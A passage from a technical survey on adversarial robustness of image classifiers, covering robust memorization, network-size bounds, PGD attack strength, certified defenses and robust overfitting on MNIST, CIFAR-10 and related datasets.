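A later experiment suggests that the training method was at least partly responsible for the collapse. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) tested a modified form of adversarial training on MNIST networks of the same type, including one with only 1 and 2 filters and 32 dense units. Only this smallest network collapsed, and only at the setting where the method matches ordinary adversarial training except that it leaves misclassified images unperturbed. At other settings, it learned to tell digits apart. A collapsed network may therefore have had unused capacity, although avoiding collapse is a much weaker result than robust memorization.

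Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, suggesting that if their upper bound is tight, the great width of their construction could be why wider networks train better. The detector network weakens this explanation because it has about as many nonzero parameters but is much narrower.

### How many training images end up robust

Robust memorization means a robust training accuracy of 100%. Yang and colleagues report accuracy under attack on test images and the gap between that and the accuracy under attack on training images. The table shows the sum of the two, which is the robust training accuracy, for ordinary adversarial training and for TRADES, which instead adds a penalty for changes in the output within the ball. The attack takes 20 steps towards each wrong label in turn.

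| Dataset and network | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 99.88% | 97.94% |
| MNIST, larger network | 99.95% | 99.72% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 91.10% | 92.44% |
| SVHN, wide residual network | 64.43% | 82.11% |
| Restricted ImageNet, ResNet50 | 90.18% | 88.35% |

On MNIST, adversarial training brings both networks close to robust memorization. Doubling the TRADES penalty widens the gap between them, with the smaller network reaching 94.05% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack and the larger one 99.53%. The stronger penalty also lowers the smaller network's accuracy on unperturbed training images to 97.5%.

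For CIFAR-10, the robust training accuracy of 91.10% means that PGD found an error in about 4,450 of the 50,000 balls. Size alone doesn't produce this robustness. An identical network with ordinary training labelled every unperturbed training image correctly, but PGD found an error in every ball.

The ratio ρ doesn't predict the order of the results. SVHN has the highest ratio and the lowest accuracy, but Restricted ImageNet has by far the lowest ratio and still doesn't reach 91%. Its network didn't fully fit the unperturbed images either, with a training accuracy of 96.22%. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes. Networks trained on smoothed digits were less robust than networks trained on rescaled original or black-and-white digits, so robustness also depends on how the data is arranged.

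The shortfall on CIFAR-10 is probably not due to a lack of parameters. Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images, which makes the test a memorization task, to check whether standard architectures can be accurate and robust on those images. The same 40-layer architecture reached 99.99% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on SVHN, and the larger MNIST network reached 99.98%. These runs used a different optimizer for the two colour datasets and possibly fewer images, so it is unclear which change raised the accuracy. Li and colleagues also cite a 2019 result of nearly 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10.

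### What an attack can miss

Attacks can miss errors, so these figures are upper limits on the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can lower them considerably. One SVHN network had a robust training accuracy of 87.41% under the 10-step PGD attack but 77.57% under the attack used in the table. For the MNIST network trained at radius 0.3, Mądry and colleagues found that robust test accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when they increased the steps from 40 to 100 and the starting points from 1 to 20.

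Mądry and colleagues found evidence in favour of PGD by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out isolated inputs with much higher loss.

PGD can miss the thin misclassified slices in the networks that handle points in groups. The output can be constant in most of the rest of the ball, so the gradient there is zero and PGD stays at its random starting point. Such a network could score nearly 100% accuracy under PGD even if most of the perturbation balls contained an error.

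A certificate avoids this problem because it proves that no input in a ball gets the wrong label. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* trains networks for such proofs. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the certified error fell from 6.51% to 4.79% as the width factor increased from 1 to 8, then rose to 5.27% at 16. Making the network deeper lowered the error from 5.28% to 4.20%. A certified error can overstate the true one, since the method may fail to prove robustness where it exists. These errors are also measured on test images, so they do not establish how many training balls a network of a given size can fit.

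No study seems to have tested the bounds directly yet by training networks of nearly minimal size on synthetic data for which the minimum is known. The basis vectors and the origin would be a natural dataset. In 100 dimensions at an ℓ2 ratio of 0.49, the first layer needs at least 25 units, and 25 units that each sum four coordinates are enough to keep the balls apart. One could train networks with 25, 50 and 100 first-layer units and large later layers to see at which width adversarial training starts to fit every ball. Failure at 25 units would be due to training, since suitable weights exist.

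### How trained and constructed networks differ

The detector network for CIFAR-10 has 100,001 layers and handles the training images one after another, while the trained network has 40 layers and applies the same filters to every image. The trained network has 55.8 million parameters, about one for every three pixel values in the training set, so unlike the detector network, it can't have a separate weight for each value.

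At these ratios, the constructed and trained networks differ less in how extreme their weights are. For CIFAR-10 with ten labels, the detectors' steepest slope is only 10/(0.212 − 0.062) ≈ 67. The networks with very long, finely tuned weights aren't relevant here, because their guarantee of Õ(√N) parameters for cubes holds only up to a ratio of about 10⁻⁹.

Mądry and colleagues examined what adversarial training had produced in their MNIST network for radius 0.3. Its first layer has 32 filters, but training left only three of them in use, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter doesn't combine neighbouring pixels. For every pixel value x it computes

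max(0, αx − β),

where α and β are the same for the whole image. The layer therefore outputs three copies of the image, each with a different threshold.

A threshold removes small perturbations. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, a background pixel with value 0 gives the output 0, and still does after an attacker raises it to 0.3. Thresholding is especially effective on MNIST because most of its pixels are close to black or white. It would probably help much less on colour photographs, which contain many intermediate values.

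Each unit in this first layer reads a single coordinate and applies a threshold, as do the first units of each detector in the constructions. Because the trained layer keeps every pixel separate, its weight matrix has the full rank of 784 and can't merge two balls. The worst dataset requires this rank at ratios above ½, but the training procedure didn't impose it. The trained network uses three thresholds in total, while the detectors use two for every pixel of every training image.

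The later layers are harder to interpret. The weights in the second convolutional layer are relatively sparse and cover a much wider range than in an ordinarily trained network. The output layer's biases are very uneven across the ten digits, and two networks trained from different starting weights developed similar biases. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the network came to predict them less readily.

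They also tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

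## Networks that must also be robust on new data

A classifier in use mostly receives inputs outside its training set. Its robust test error is the probability that the ball around a new input, drawn from the same distribution as the training data, contains a misclassified point. Robust memorization does not bound this error, because it fixes the output only in the balls around the N training points.

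### What a memorizing network does between the balls

Detector networks can perform poorly away from the training points. Li and colleagues give detectors only to the training points with label +1. Their network sums the detector values, multiplies the result by 4 and subtracts 2.5. Far from all the +1 training points, the output is below −½, so the network assigns the label −1. It therefore misclassifies a new example of class +1 that lies far from those points, even without a perturbation.

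The detector network of Yu, Gao and Zhang also defaults to class 1, because it outputs 0 where no detector is above 0, and the label nearest to 0 is 1. With the distances measured for CIFAR-10 and a radius of 0.031, every detector falls to 0 by an ℓ∞ distance of 0.181 from its training image. New images are usually much farther than that from any training image. When Yang and colleagues gave the images random labels, the average test image was 0.475 from the nearest training image with a different label, and that comparison leaves out only the training images with the same label, about a tenth of them. The network would therefore put a typical new photograph in class 1, whatever it shows.

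Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, start from a network that classifies new inputs well but isn't robust. They keep its output outside the training balls and replace it with the training labels inside them, which takes Õ(Nd) extra parameters. The combined network has almost no error on unperturbed new inputs and no robust training error, but it is about as vulnerable to perturbations of new inputs as the original network.

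Adversarially trained networks are also much less robust on new data than on their training data. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues withstood attacks on more than 90% of its training images. On test images, its accuracy was 84% without an attack but only 44% under a 10-step PGD attack.

### Linearly separable classes that need exponentially many parameters

Li and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes, a network needs exponentially many parameters in d to reach a low robust test error, even though a single hyperplane separates the classes.

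For ℓ∞, let K be 1/(2ε), rounded down. The construction uses one point for each of the K^(d−1) ways to choose the first d − 1 coordinates from the values 1/K, 2/K, …, 1. Each point gets an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above ½ for label +1 and slightly below ½ for label −1, with a shift of at most μ. Any two points differ by at least 1/K ≥ 2ε in some coordinate, so the classes are at least 2ε apart. A threshold at ½ on the last coordinate classifies every point correctly.

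An attacker can erase this information. Each ball contains the point whose last coordinate is exactly ½, and there a robust network has to work out the label from the other coordinates. Since the labels are arbitrary, a family of networks that is robust for every labelling shatters K^(d−1) points. The VC dimension is O(P²), so P must be at least of order K^((d−1)/2). (The published exponent is (d−1)/6, because Li and colleagues first embed all architectures with P parameters in one network with about P³. Counting the architectures, as in the section on VC dimension, avoids this loss.)

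Even if the network may fail on 10% of the n = K^(d−1) balls, the VC dimension v of the family of networks must still be at least a tenth of n. Each of the 2^n labellings must agree, on at least 90% of the points, with a labelling that the networks can produce. Each labelling they produce is this close to at most about 2^(0.47n) labellings, so they must produce at least about 2^(0.53n). A family with VC dimension v can produce at most (en/v)^v labellings, where e ≈ 2.718, and this is too few if v is below n/10.

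With the dimension and class distance of CIFAR-10, K is 4, so the construction contains about 10^1849 images. Even the published exponent gives a bound on the order of 10^308 parameters. The images cover every combination of four levels across all colour values but one, so nearly all of them look like random noise. The class depends on a small shift in one colour value of one pixel.

### Which classes and distributions the bound covers

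For every robustness ratio ρ between 0 and 1, there is a pair of classes on which every network below the stated size fails, and this size bound doesn't shrink with ρ. The pair depends on ρ because the shift in the last coordinate must not exceed the radius μ. If the classes stay fixed and μ falls below the shift, the threshold at ½ becomes robust and the problem is easy. The difficulty therefore depends on the points lying within μ of the only simple boundary, as well as on the separation between the classes.

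The theorem covers the uniform distribution on the constructed points, for which the proof gives a robust test error of at least about 10%. It also covers any distribution that gives every region at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the uniform distribution, with an error bound proportional to that fraction. It does not cover a distribution concentrated on N of the points, because a network with about Nd parameters can memorize them robustly.

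Li and colleagues extend the result to any kind of model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, including networks with sigmoid units. The task is still easy without perturbations, since an efficient algorithm can learn a linear classifier with error at most β from on the order of d/β² examples.

A huge network wouldn't solve the robust task in practice either, because the labels of new points can't be inferred from those of the training points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a general version of this. For any number of training examples, there is a family of two-class problems on which every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%, even though each problem has a perfectly robust classifier and an easily learned linear classifier for unperturbed inputs.

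The required network size and number of training examples can also rise together when inputs are not perturbed. Yu and colleagues (2025) show that, for networks with one hidden layer, some distributions require more training examples than the number of hidden units needed to represent the distribution. With fewer examples, any network that minimizes the training loss generalizes poorly.

### A smooth robust classifier and its size

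Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that robustness and accuracy don't conflict on separated data. Their proof uses a classifier that measures the distance from the input to each class, divides it by ε and picks the class with the smallest result. At an input from class y, the value for y is 0 and all others are at least 2. Moving the input by less than ε changes each value by less than 1, so class y still has the smallest value. The function is also smooth, in that its values change at a rate of at most 1/ε.

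They concluded that real networks have low robust test accuracy because of current training methods. They acknowledged that the theorem covers all possible inputs in each class, while they measured distances only between images in the datasets. But the test images were also well separated from training images of other classes, so they still expected high robust accuracy to be possible on these test sets.

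Li and colleagues replied that a network of reasonable size may be unable to represent this function. The distances in it are distances to whole classes, which can have complicated shapes. They show that a ReLU network can approximate the function well enough for robustness at ratio ρ with about

(1/((1 − ρ)ε))^d

parameters, for data with coordinates between 0 and 1. If separation is the only assumption, an exponential number is also necessary, and perturbations have nothing to do with it. A grid with spacing 2ε fills the whole cube with exponentially many points, every labelling of them is separated, and a network must be able to produce all these labellings just to classify the unperturbed points. This is why their main theorem adds the condition that the classes be linearly separable.

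From these results they conjecture that low robust test accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of practical networks, not from the training algorithms. The theorems don't show whether this is true for photographs. Yang and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but don't bound its size, and the reply bounds the size for classes that don't resemble photographs. Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images, but these don't answer the question either, because fitting those images is again robust memorization.

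### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

Real images might be easier because they fill only a small part of the d-dimensional input space. Li and colleagues therefore consider data on a manifold, a curved surface within that space that has k dimensions, where k is much smaller than d. They cite a study that compressed MNIST images from 784 pixels to about 10 numbers.

Their construction covers the manifold with small patches and projects each patch to O(k log d) dimensions, which nearly preserves distances up to a common factor. It then approximates the smooth classifier on each patch and blends the pieces together. The number of parameters is about

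(√d/((1 − ρ)ε))^(O(k log d)).

They summarize this as exp(O(k)), which omits the logarithms of d in the exponent. For MNIST with k = 10 and a radius of 0.1, the formula gives about 10^134 if all hidden constants are 1, compared with 10^447 for the formula without the manifold. Even the smaller size is far beyond any network that could exist.

The guarantee also covers only perturbed inputs that lie on the manifold. An attack that adds a faint noise pattern to an image of a digit will usually move the image off the manifold, where the theorem doesn't apply.

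The matching lower bound is of order

(1/(2ε·√(d/k)))^(k/2),

for manifolds that satisfy a curvature condition. It grows exponentially with k only if 2ε·√(d/k) is below 1. For MNIST this quantity is about 6.5, so the bound is empty. With the CIFAR-10 distances, k would have to exceed 138. The proof places many separated points on the manifold and gives them arbitrary labels, without using the perturbations or requiring linearly separable classes. It therefore shows that arbitrary labels on a manifold are expensive, not that robustness adds to their cost.

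### Robust overfitting

Experiments that track robustness during training give more direct evidence about the cause. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that the robust test error of adversarially trained networks reaches a minimum and then rises, while the robust training loss keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
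|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Expressive power can't explain the increase, because the architecture is the same at both times. Training finds weights that reach 43.2% on CIFAR-10, but further training moves away from them. Rice and colleagues also report that changing the network's size doesn't prevent the effect. The exponential bound could at most help explain the errors that remain at the best point.

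The exponential bound is the same at every radius, so it also doesn't explain why robust overfitting depends on the radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained at radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and finds much milder robust overfitting at 2/255.

Larger networks fit the training balls better. Li and Li trained 34-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the standard width. Training accuracy under PGD attack rose from 64.19% to 79.82%, 97.37% and 99.57%. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack remained large at first and narrowed only gradually in the larger networks.

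They also prove that adversarial training can end in robust overfitting even when a robust solution exists. In their model, an image consists of several patches. One contains a signal of strength α, whose sign gives the label, and the others contain random noise. The attack can weaken the signal by slightly less than α. A convolutional network with one hidden layer first learns the signal from the unperturbed images, which the training loss also includes. This learning then nearly stops, because the attacked images contain almost no signal. Finally, the network memorizes each training image's noise, which the attack leaves unchanged. New images contain different noise, so the robust test error is at least about ½, while the error on unperturbed images is close to zero.

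The same architecture can represent a classifier that is robust to these attacks. If all filters point along the signal, the noise has no effect on the output, and the attack can't reverse the sign. The failure in this model is therefore due to training. The accompanying simulation, which had a robust test accuracy of 17.5%, is weaker evidence because its attack radius equals the full signal strength. An attacker could remove the signal completely, so no classifier could have done well.

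Recent experiments fit the idea that networks memorize noise. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracks test images that were robust at the best point of training but later lost that robustness. The network still classified them correctly without an attack, which suggests it had kept the useful features but moved its decision boundary closer to these images.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) attributes part of the problem to particular training examples. In its simplified model, an example is hard if its informative feature is weaker than the perturbation. Training on more hard examples lowers robust accuracy on all test examples, although it raises accuracy on unperturbed hard ones. Researchers haven't agreed on one explanation. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists expressive power as one possibility, along with the amount of data, the stability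 of the training algorithm and the course of training.

Remedies have had limited success. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, and reduced the gap between robust training and test accuracy on SVHN from 25.7 to 6.5 percentage points. The gap shrank mostly because robust training accuracy fell from 79.9% to 64.4%, while robust test accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, dropout slightly lowered the robust test accuracy of ordinary adversarial training.

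Rice and colleagues found that stopping training early worked at least as well as every other remedy they tried, except training with additional unlabelled images. That method gave unstable results but at some points beat early stopping. This suggests that the remaining errors on new images are at least partly due to a lack of data, which a larger network alone wouldn't fix.
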